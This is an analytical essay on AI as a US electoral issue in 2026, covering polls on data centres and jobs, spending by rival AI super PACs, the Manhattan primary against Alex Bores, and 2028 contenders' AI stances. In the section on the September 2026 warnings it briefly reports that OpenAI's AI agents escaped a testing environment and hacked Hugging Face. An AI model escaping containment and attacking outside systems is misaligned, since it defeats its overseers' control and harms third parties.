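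Candidates care about how many votes would switch. Suppose that, in an electorate of 1,000, 20 of the 30 voters who care most about AI already support the candidate they prefer on the issue, and the other 10 would switch from one nominee to the other. Those 10 are 1% of the electorate, but they would change the margin by two percentage points because each switch subtracts a vote from one nominee and adds it to the other. Recent presidential elections have been decided by smaller margins in several states. A very small group could therefore matter, but none of the four questions measures its size.

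### Did AI move votes in November 2026?

The exit poll does not show that AI decided most votes. Nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026), so many of the voters who cited AI must also have cited the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

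CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This probably doesn't independently confirm the NBC figure, because the two reports may well rest on the same interviews. The polling firm SSRS conducted the 2026 exit polls for a consortium of news organisations, and its joint clients the previous year included both networks, according to CBS News (2025).

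People who disliked data centres mostly voted for Democrats. Aidan Yao, an analyst at the Amundi Investment Institute, said the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. But CBS News (2026), summarising the exit polls, called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", driven by prices and the economy.

Voters who call data centres a major factor in their choice could favour one party heavily even if the issue changed no votes. In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 52 vote Democratic and 48 vote Republican, all because of food prices. When asked whether data centres were a major factor, 36 of the Democratic voters and 20 of the Republican voters say yes, so 64% of the 56 who say yes voted Democratic. Democratic voters might be readier to say yes because their candidates had talked about data centres for months, and voters often explain their choice with their own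 side's arguments.

The CBS poll gives the clearest reason to doubt that voters will change their votes over AI. Most Republicans in the poll opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

The best evidence on the other side comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described by its organisers in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among people who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, so Democrats' dislike of data centres doesn't fully explain the pattern. But the researchers surveyed people only once, and something else could explain both their opposition and their voting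 plans. Trump had loudly defended data centres, and people who had soured on him might have turned against both data centres and his party. In Pew's July survey, 42% of registered voters thought of their vote as a vote against Trump.

Researchers could get a better answer by interviewing the same people before and after they learned where their candidates stood on AI, or by showing randomly chosen groups of voters the same candidate with different positions on AI. The exit polls used neither method. AI, or at least data centres, may have changed some votes in 2026, but we can't tell from these figures whether it was one voter in a hundred or one in ten.

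### Data centres, jobs, children and loss of control

Voters' various worries about AI differ in how far they support safety policy.

Data centres have produced the strongest reaction. Opposition to a local data centre was 65% in the August survey, 70% in a Fox News poll that Axios reported the same month, and 76% in the NBC exit poll. Voters also approved dozens of local ballot measures to restrict data centres. When asked for reasons, 28% of respondents in the August survey mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

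A company could answer most of those complaints with quieter cooling and its own power supply, or by building in another state, and still train the same model. Nationwide restrictions could affect training itself, since developers need enormous amounts of computing power. CBS also found that most voters thought AI does more harm than good, and that those who did were more likely to oppose data centres. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that this opposition reflects a wider fear of losing jobs and livelihoods. He may be right, though this view suits his group's aims. Advocates who want to use this anger have to persuade people who object to data centres that the AI systems are dangerous too.

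More people worry about jobs. In February 2026, 62% of voters told the Republican polling firm Cygnal (2026) that AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and 9% said the reverse. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to protect workers. *Milken-Harris Poll* (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026) reports that 80% of Americans want AI workforce programmes now. Such programmes, like Mark Kelly's plan for displaced workers, would do little for safety. Slowing AI down would help with both jobs and safety, but workers might stop supporting a slowdown once the government had offered them a decent income.

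Worries about children mostly concern chatbots. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* quotes a campaigner who attributes voters' anger to AI systems that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. Parents might want age limits or the right to sue a company, which would do little about biological weapons. But child-protection and AI safety advocates both have reason to oppose federal preemption, since states have passed both kinds of law and a broad federal override could remove both. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a research group that promotes marriage and family life, polled voters on preemption three times in 2025 and reports overwhelming opposition in both parties.

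Preventing loss of control is the issue closest to what safety advocates want, and it polls well. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But it is hard to imagine many people calling this unimportant, and the question did not mention trade-offs such as slower economic growth or a Chinese lead. About half of the same respondents also gave high priority to promoting innovation.

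Most people don't separate these concerns. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the AP that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up *The Terminator*. A politician who promised him retraining would have addressed only his worry about his job.

### Polls that advocates commission

Much of the polling on specific safety rules comes from groups that campaign for them. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran the 2023 poll that found 72% for slowing down. It is a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path", according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. The institute polled 1,007 likely voters through web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, according to its *AI Toplines* (2026). That margin covers chance variation in who answers but not the effect of a slanted question.

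ARI (2026), a survey by Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Republican voters how the federal government should approach "risky AI systems". Half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41% chose a rule that the government must approve systems before release, and 9% chose "neither", the only other answer. Because the question called the systems risky and no option described leaving the decision to companies, the results don't show that nine in ten Republicans want the government to approve AI models.

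The Fox News poll of December 2025 offered more options, and voters were much more divided. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% picked the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. A candidate who promises presidential control of AI would therefore be offering something few voters preferred, at least before the incidents of 2026.

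Advocates also often ask voters whether a candidate's position would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. In a late 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress, 61% of Democrats said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to stop states from regulating AI. But in a general election that member would have a Republican opponent and a record on issues like abortion and health care, so most of the 61% would surely vote for the Democrat anyway. The member would be at greater risk of losing their votes in a primary, where they might have another Democrat to choose.

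Advocates' polls still show the general direction of opinion correctly, since independent pollsters have also found large majorities for caution. But their figures on support for particular policies, and on how many votes would supposedly change, deserve distrust.

### The warnings of September 2026

Several events in 2026 gave people new reasons to think about AI. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

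The warnings were unusual because they came from Amodei, who had billions of dollars to lose from a slowdown. Campaigners had given similar warnings for years, but voters could suppose they were exaggerating. Politicians could now quote someone who could hardly be called an enemy of AI, and many possible 2028 contenders spoke up within days.

The warnings' effect on voters is harder to measure. AP-NORC began its interviews 12 days after Amodei's essay, when attention was probably near its peak, and 64% said "too fast". Without an earlier answer to the same question, we can't tell whether that share had risen. The 2023 poll, which used different wording, found a larger majority for slowing down. Since most people already wanted caution, the warnings had more room to raise the issue's importance to voters than to change their opinions.

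They did not put AI near the top of voters' concerns. AI still came last in the poll Bores's organisation ran that same month. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's pre-election survey at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC survey also put living costs well ahead of AI.

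People can hear a lot about an issue without making it a priority. In June 2026, before any of the September warnings, 48% of 1,033 registered voters told Narrative Strategies (2026) that they had recently seen, read or heard "a lot" about AI. Only 36% said the same about health care costs, which voters rank much higher.

### Who would vote on AI?

Political scientists have long known that most people have opinions on many issues but base their votes on very few. Philip Converse used the term "issue public" in 1964 for the minority who care strongly about a particular issue. In *Government Policy and Citizen Passion* (1990), the political psychologist Jon Krosnick found that voters who attached great personal importance to an issue were better at telling the candidates' positions on it apart and gave those positions more weight when choosing. Most people belonged to only a few issue publics,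 and belonging to one was a poor predictor of which others a person would join.

An AI issue public would therefore be much smaller than the 64% who find the pace too fast. Navigator's 1% is a rough guide, and perhaps too low, because Navigator asked about Congress's priorities while Krosnick was interested in what people cared about personally. Someone could believe that inflation is the country's biggest problem and still refuse to vote for a candidate who dismisses the danger from AI. A better survey would ask respondents how important AI is to them personally, count only those who choose the strongest answer, and check whether they know what the candidates have said about it.

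Krosnick and his colleagues later traced this kind of concern to material self-interest, identification with a group the issue affects, and deeply held values. All three seem to apply to AI, but in different people. Residents near a proposed data centre have a material interest. Illustrators and truck drivers may feel that AI threatens people like them. Many safety advocates will not be affected in either of these ways, but care because they think AI could kill a great many people.

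There may be several small AI issue publics that do not all want the same thing. A candidate could win over opponents of data centers with a moratorium on construction, and people worried about their jobs with a tax on automation, without promising anything to voters concerned about AI safety. Safety advocates could still benefit from an alliance with the other two groups, particularly in support of a general slowdown, but they would have to insist on their own demands.

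Politicians also act on their beliefs about voters, which may be out of date. In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff thought AI or data centres would be among the three most important issues to voters in the midterms, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Many of them presumably think differently after seeing candidates win by campaigning on AI. Candidates who believe their colleagues won because of AI will prepare for questions about it in 2028, even if that belief comes from misleading exit polls.

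### Will the attention last until 2028?

Public attention to a problem often fades before anyone has solved it. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, introduced the term "issue-attention cycle" for this pattern. At first experts worry about a problem and the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are also very confident that society can fix the problem. They gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Some get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and attention shifts to another issue. Interest in the original problem usually stays higher than it was before the alarm, and any agencies or programmes created in the meantime tend to survive.

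Voters' concern about gun policy faded quickly in 2022. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, that May, 55% of voters rated gun policy extremely important to their vote, level with the economy. Gallup (2022) reported that the figure had fallen by 17 points four months later. Congress had passed a modest gun law in between, which may have satisfied some people.

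The timing is bad for AI safety advocates if AI follows that course. The first Democratic primary comes sixteen months after Amodei's essay, and the general election nearly 26 months after it. Attention could fade sooner if the country starts to feel the costs of restricting AI. The midterm results had already worried investors who see data centre construction as a pillar of the economy, and an AI slowdown that hurt retirement savings would turn some people who now tell pollsters they want one against it. A weak federal law could have the same effect as the gun law, by making voters feel that the problem had been dealt with.

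Downs thought a problem was more likely to go through the cycle if it harmed a minority, arose from arrangements that benefit most people or a powerful few, and was not exciting enough to hold an audience for long. AI partly fits this description. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, nearly half of voters said they used AI at least monthly, and few have suffered serious harm from it. But AI is interesting, and it keeps changing. Gun deaths continue at a fairly steady rate between the massacres that make the news, whereas AI companies release more capable systems every few months, and each can fail or frighten people in a new way.

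McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election. Extrapolating from studies in which AI capabilities double about every four months, he concludes that the best models on election day will be 250 times more capable than those available when he wrote. It is hard to know what that number would mean to a voter. His stronger argument is that people will respond when AI disrupts their own lives. If AI puts millions out of work before November 2028, it will no longer harm only a minority, and public attention could last for years. But those voters would mainly want help with their jobs and incomes.

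The surge in attention in September 2026 will probably not last until the primaries. More incidents seem likely, and each could revive attention for a few months, but advocates can't choose when they happen. A serious AI accident in January 2028 would affect the primaries far more than the same accident in March 2027. Members of the issue publics are likely to keep caring about AI between incidents, and advocates can find and organise them in advance. The share of voters who name AI as an issue without prompting in late 2027 will be a better guide to whether concern is growing than another poll on whether AI is moving too fast.

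## What did AI money and AI campaigning achieve in the 2026 midterms?

In March 2025 an AI safety advocate argued on an internet forum that the movement should not wait until the 2028 presidential race to try electoral politics, and suggested starting with the 2026 midterms. The writer assumed that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive before 2033. On that assumption, 2028 would be the most important election to win, and advocates would be foolish to use it to learn how elections work.

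The post also listed questions that people in ordinary politics can usually answer about their own side, but that AI safety advocates mostly could not. Who are the movement's base and its swing voters? Which groups and institutions does it most need as allies, and how much support can it expect? Which messages work, which issues do voters trust it on, and which of its people do they like best? How do its campaigns tend to fail? How would its opponents answer these questions, and what could the movement gain from knowing? The writer doubted that anyone could find the answers by thinking alone, and thought the best way was to run a campaign.

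Twenty months later, advocates and their opponents in the AI industry had each spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races. Their most expensive fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan.

### The rival networks

Leading the Future launched first, in August 2025, with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. In mid-October 2026 it added a third, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data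 centres. Zac Moffatt, who runs the network with Josh Vlasto, says it wants America to keep leading the world in AI.

Public First followed a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Brad Carson leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values. Their parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has publicly said it gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, and it gave another $20 million in July. According to WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, and pointed to the "vast resources" going to groups that oppose regulation. Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that suit its business.

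*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First Action from using Anthropic's money on elections. That money could still help campaigns indirectly, because if it pays for the group's lobbying, more of the other donors' money is free for campaigns. By the end of September, the group had passed about $23 million to its two party arms. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that Anthropic's staff also gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

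The third group, Guardrails Alliance, is much smaller. Democratic organisers founded it in 2026 with backing from tech workers, and it had nearly $400,000 in the bank that summer, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It supports AI safety rules and workers' rights, and opposes what it sees as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. Unlike Public First, it could attack AI companies without attacking one of its own sponsors.

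### The crypto model

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry set up for the 2024 elections. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Vlasto is a spokesman for both. Fairshake raised an enormous sum and spent generously to help friendly candidates in both parties. It also spent heavily against a few critics, which would make other politicians hesitate to criticize the industry. White's *Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* reports that the industry spent over $130 million on the 2024 elections. An article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office puts Fairshake's spending at $200 million.

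Fairshake's most famous target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who wanted strict rules for crypto. He lost his seat in 2024, and Fairshake announced that this was "thanks to our efforts". In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act with votes from both parties. The crypto industry had wanted this law, which covers stablecoins (crypto tokens pegged to the dollar). White believes the spending worked, and also credits it with weaker regulators and access to the president.

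Fairshake's effect on voters is much less certain. Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024 while Brown lost by less than four, so Brown may well have lost even without crypto money against him. He ran again in 2026 and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him, more than it had in 2024.

A Fairshake spokesman said its candidates had won 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorted the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

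Still, Fairshake could have influenced Congress without swaying many voters. A legislator who believes a super PAC can end their career may avoid provoking it, even if the belief is false. Leading the Future hoped legislators would fear it in the same way when they considered AI regulation. It would lose that advantage if they saw it spend heavily and fail.

### How much did each side spend?

Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on Federal Election Commission filings, shows only $80.8 million raised by its super PACs. Some of the difference may have gone to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors. Some may never have arrived, since NDTV Profit's *AI Safety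 Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes the $140 million as "committed", and Brockman later backed out of giving a planned $25 million.

The spending figures differ because some count only independent expenditures, which are payments for things like advertisements that support or oppose a candidate, made without the involvement of any candidate's campaign. Leading the Future reported $37.3 million of these, which matches press accounts of about $27 million spent on primaries and $10 million on the general election. But the network raised $80.8 million and had just over $20 million left at the end, so it spent around $60 million in all. The other $23 million or so presumably covered staff, consultants, polling and races outside the federal tally, such as the one for Florida governor. That would explain why NDTV Profit says it spent "at least" $54 million.

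Public First says it spent more than $63 million. Its two party arms reported $26.4 million in independent expenditures by 1 December, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Its lead committee also gave $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener in California. The public cannot verify most of the rest, because nonprofits do not have to itemise spending on lobbying, organising and many kinds of advertising for the Federal Election Commission.

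| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money it said it had raised | $140 million by April | $80 million by June |
| Total midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Independent expenditures in federal filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Share of those on Alex Bores's primary | $8.2 million against him | $15.0 million for him |
| Candidates it backed who won in November | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

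The industry outspent the safety side by about $11 million in the filings that outsiders can check, but not in the larger totals. Stan's figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats covers all AI super PACs, and the two big networks account for roughly four-fifths of it.

Neither side has been fully open about its money. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's investigation. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

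### The fight over Alex Bores

New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the primary decides who represents it. Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for developers of advanced AI. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent $8.2 million against him. Three-quarters of the donations to his own campaign came from outside the state, many from wealthy AI safety advocates, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

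Bores came second on 23 June 2026. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, was a distant third.

Bores's defeat does not show that the AI industry bought the result. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups favouring AI safety spent $19 million for Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher was also the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. If Bloomberg's money is added to Leading the Future's, outside spending on the two sides was about equal. The attacks may have lost Bores some votes and won him others by making him famous as the man the AI industry wanted to beat. Without polls that tracked voters as they saw the advertisements, we cannot tell which effect was bigger.

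The industry gained little in policy from his defeat, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same rules. In his victory speech he told the two companies he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly meant as a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them that writing an AI law without the industry's input would make them a target, while Public First wanted to show that it would protect politicians who did so.

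Both signals were rather weak. Public First could not save the candidate it cared about most, and Leading the Future frightened its own supporters. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman dropped his second $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again. A week after the primary, Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million, which its organisers credited to a backlash against the industry's spending (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Organisers have an incentive to tell donors that support is surging, but the total was four times what Anthropic had given by then.

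### The legislators who won

Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws did get to Congress. Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then California's reporting law, SB 53. He was at least as prominent as Bores in regulating AI, yet Leading the Future appears not to have opposed him. In its filings, the group reported spending $8.2 million against Democrats, all of it against Bores.

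Wiener's victory is weak evidence that a politician can defy the AI industry and win, because the industry's main network never opposed him. He had also represented San Francisco in the state senate for almost a decade, so voters had many reasons besides AI to like or dislike him. His win does show that someone who wrote the country's best-known AI safety bills can be elected in the city where many AI companies are based.

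Manny Rutinel had a harder race, in Colorado's closely divided 8th district. He had championed Colorado's AI law and made his support for state regulation central to his campaign. Public First's Democratic arm spent about $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Rutinel won, but Democrats were winning seats like this one around the country.

Public First may have made more difference in North Carolina. It spent $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, against a progressive challenger in the March primary. Foushee won narrowly, and even a small effect can decide a close race, so AI safety money is more likely to have changed the result there than in Wiener's or Rutinel's race.

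### Losses in November

By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Campaign finance observers he spoke to attributed this to the companies noticing how much voters disliked AI. Leading the Future had another explanation. It thought money was more effective in primaries, where it could introduce candidates to voters and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which cites TechCrunch.

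The network made one large exception, spending about $5 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Graham got 46.5% of the vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Two Republican House candidates, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each.

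The Republicans Public First backed also did badly. In Florida's 25th district, Defending Our Values spent about $1.6 million to help Scott Singer win his primary, slightly more than half of it supporting him and the rest attacking a rival. In November Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped in his primary.

Guardrails Alliance had more success with less money. It spent over $1 million each against Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and both lost. It also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, the fellow Democrat who beat Gomez. Two races are too few to judge its methods, and Flint was running as a Republican in a terrible year for Republicans.

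Candidates who won with the AI industry's support may still disappoint their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's biggest Democratic beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails" for AI. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, is closer to the group's position and stresses "American innovation and competitiveness".

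The industry may not need many reliable allies, however. As its spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out after the election, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Leading the Future can succeed by helping to block a bill, while Public First has to help pass one. But a national rulebook that overrides state laws would also need 60 votes.

### The data centre votes

Voters also voted directly against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict their construction. The two tallies may use different definitions of a measure or come from different stages of the count, but in both the industry lost almost everywhere.

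These votes are in one way better evidence of voters' views on AI than any congressional race, because a data-centre measure is only about data centres, while a congressional candidate also has a party and positions on abortion, taxes and the president. The measures also changed policy immediately, without relying on elected officials to keep their promises.

But campaigners usually put a measure on the ballot where residents are already angry, so 40 out of 41 is weaker evidence of national opinion than it looks. The measures also apply only locally, so companies can still train the same models elsewhere. AI safety advocates can learn from these campaigns how to win a local majority, though they would have to win it for a different policy.

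### Cause and coincidence

The Democrats' national victory makes all of these results hard to interpret. Democrats won the governorship of Texas and Senate seats in Ohio and South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how many of their winners had attacked data centres or technology companies. Gina Hinojosa did so in Texas, Brown in Ohio, and Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

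That is a generous reading. Supporting data centres may have cost some Republicans votes, but Republicans backed by the safety side also lost, and Democrats backed by the industry won. In Florida's 25th district, the candidate Leading the Future had supported beat the one Public First had supported, which counts against the idea that voters were punishing AI money. Most voters there probably didn't know which AI group had helped which candidate in a primary months earlier. The results fit a simpler explanation, that people voted for or against a party.

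The networks' success rates are even weaker evidence of what their spending achieved. House incumbents usually win more than nine times in ten, so a group could match Leading the Future's 41 out of 48 by backing incumbents at random and spending nothing. Its rate would suggest that the money helped only if its candidates had done better than similar candidates it didn't back. Public First had a lower rate, 10 out of 17, but it chose fewer races and some harder ones.

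The August 2026 survey that linked opposition to data centres with plans to vote Democratic is better evidence of an effect, but it covered voters' opinions, not advertisements. It cannot show that a super PAC persuaded people, or that Democrats who talked about AI did better than those who didn't. A fairer test would compare Democrats who campaigned on data centres with Democrats in similar districts who ignored the issue. It would have to account for the fact that candidates campaign on the issue where it is already popular.

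Field experiments from earlier elections give some idea of what to expect. In these experiments, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters and leaves a similar group alone, and researchers compare how the two groups intend to vote. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments, including nine of their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that contact had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Some early contact changed minds, but the effect faded before election day.

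They found more persuasion in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns. The likely reason is that most people vote by party in a general election, where the ballot lists each candidate's party. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party and voters often know little else about them, so a single advertisement or doorstep conversation can matter more. This also applies to Gomez's race, where both candidates were Democrats.

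Kalla and Broockman did find an exception in general elections. Campaigns could persuade people when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would mind. A Republican who defended data centres in 2026 may have fitted that description. "Data Center Darline" was an attempt to make Graham fit it, but whether it worked is unknown.

Most of these experiments tested canvassing, post and phone calls, while AI super PACs spend largely on advertising. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, 2022) compared places that saw different amounts of advertising between 2000 and 2018. It found that television advertisements persuaded some voters, but had much larger effects in contests for lower offices than in presidential ones. People already know a great deal about the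 two presidential nominees by November.

Elon Musk's spending in 2026 supports the same conclusion. He spent roughly $224 million to help Republicans in Texas, about six times what Leading the Future reported spending in the whole country, and Democrats still won nearly all the statewide races. Perhaps Republicans would have lost by more without him. But this should discourage advocates who hope to decide a presidential general election with a few tens of millions of dollars, though the primary results and the experiments give them some hope.

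### What the advocates learned, and what comes next

After the 2026 races, advocates can answer some of the forum post's questions and know much more about how their opponents behave. Leading the Future targeted one legislator as a warning to others, did not target a more famous one, and mostly backed candidates who were likely to win. Its donors also proved sensitive to embarrassment. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

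Safety advocates also know two ways their own campaigns can fail. They can spend too much on a single favourite, as Public First's two party arms did when they put 57% of their independent expenditures into Bores's race. They can also depend on an AI company. Anthropic's support gave the safety side money it could not easily have found elsewhere, but it also let Lasher present the race as a quarrel between two corporations and himself as the only independent candidate.

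Opponents of data centres are possible allies for AI safety advocates. They can win votes almost anywhere they get a measure on the ballot, but nobody has shown that they will support rules on AI models. The movement also now has two well-liked members of Congress, Wiener and Rutinel, who have both won elections in their own right.

The midterms left most questions about voters unanswered. Advocates know who gives them money, but have not identified a base of people who vote for candidates because of AI safety. Bores's second place doesn't show how many such voters there are, since his supporters may have liked his other policies or disliked Lasher. The results also don't show which messages work, because campaigns warned about lost jobs, electricity bills, harm to children and human extinction, often in the same speech, and did so during a Democratic landslide. A randomised test in a primary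 could compare the messages, and would cost far less than $15 million.

Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign. It has just over $20 million left, which could have a large effect in a few House primaries but not in a presidential general election. Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose candidates the AI industry supports. Public First's two party arms had about $1.3 million between them at the end of September, though their parent's balance is private. Some of the network's donors want Carson to run for president. All three groups could quickly raise more money, as the summer of 2026 showed, if another fight like the one over Bores motivated their donors.

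## Where do the likely 2028 candidates stand, and is AI safety becoming a party issue?

None of the eleven politicians in the table below had declared by early December 2026. Vance has come closest to sounding like a candidate. Cyprus Mail's *Vance lays out early 2028 pitch, signalling path beyond Trump* (2026) describes his 1 December speech at Samford University as his clearest vision yet of a possible campaign, though he did not say whether he would run. He led the early polls of Republicans, but more recent ones show Secretary of State Marco Rubio about level with him. Rubio told Vanity Fair that he would support Vance if Vance ran, but that was in December 2025, when Vance was further ahead.

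The table gives some of each contender's most informative statements and actions. A dash means the contender has no well-known position on the subject.

| Contender | Loss of control and safety rules | Jobs and data centres | Record in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance (R), vice president | Sees no evidence that AI will destroy human life (September 2026) | AI could turn Americans into "wage slaves" (December 2026) | Spoke against "excessive regulation" in Paris (February 2025); reportedly helped Jensen Huang return to Nvidia (November 2026) |
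| Marco Rubio (R), secretary of state | Warned as a senator that deepfakes threatened national security (July 2018) | — | His department launched Pax Silica, an agreement with allies on AI supply chains (December 2025) |
| Ron DeSantis (R), governor of Florida | Objects on moral grounds to AI supplanting people (early 2026) | Wants towns to be able to refuse data centres (December 2025) | Proposed a state "bill of rights" for AI (December 2025) |
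| Gavin Newsom (D), governor of California | Ordered a study of a mandatory "kill switch" (September 2026) | Vetoed a bill to limit automated management of workers (October 2025) | Vetoed SB 1047 (September 2024); signed SB 53 (September 2025) |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D), representative from New York | Takes safety seriously but calls tech oligarchs the biggest threat (September 2026) | Proposed a national moratorium on new data centres with Bernie Sanders (March 2026) | Co-sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence (September 2026) |
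| Jon Ossoff (D), senator from Georgia | Wants inspectors in AI companies, legislation and a treaty (September 2026) | — | Chaired a Senate hearing on AI and human rights (June 2023) |
| Kamala Harris (D), former vice president | Called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons existential threats (November 2023) | Met labour and civil rights leaders about AI's risks (July 2023) | Announced the federal AI Safety Institute (November 2023) |
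| Pete Buttigieg (D), former transportation secretary | Says AI "of course" threatens humanity; wants a kill switch (September 2026) | Wrote that the country was underreacting to AI's economic effects (July 2025) | His department made companies report crashes of automated vehicles (June 2021) |
| Josh Shapiro (D), governor of Pennsylvania | Wants federal rules requiring independent oversight (September 2026) | Welcomed a $20 billion Amazon data centre plan (June 2025), then turned more restrictive (2026) | Signed an order on the state's own use of generative AI (September 2023) |
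| JB Pritzker (D), governor of Illinois | Called for immediate action by the industry and Washington (September 2026) | Proposed suspending tax breaks for data centres (February 2026) | Signed a law restricting AI therapy (August 2025) |
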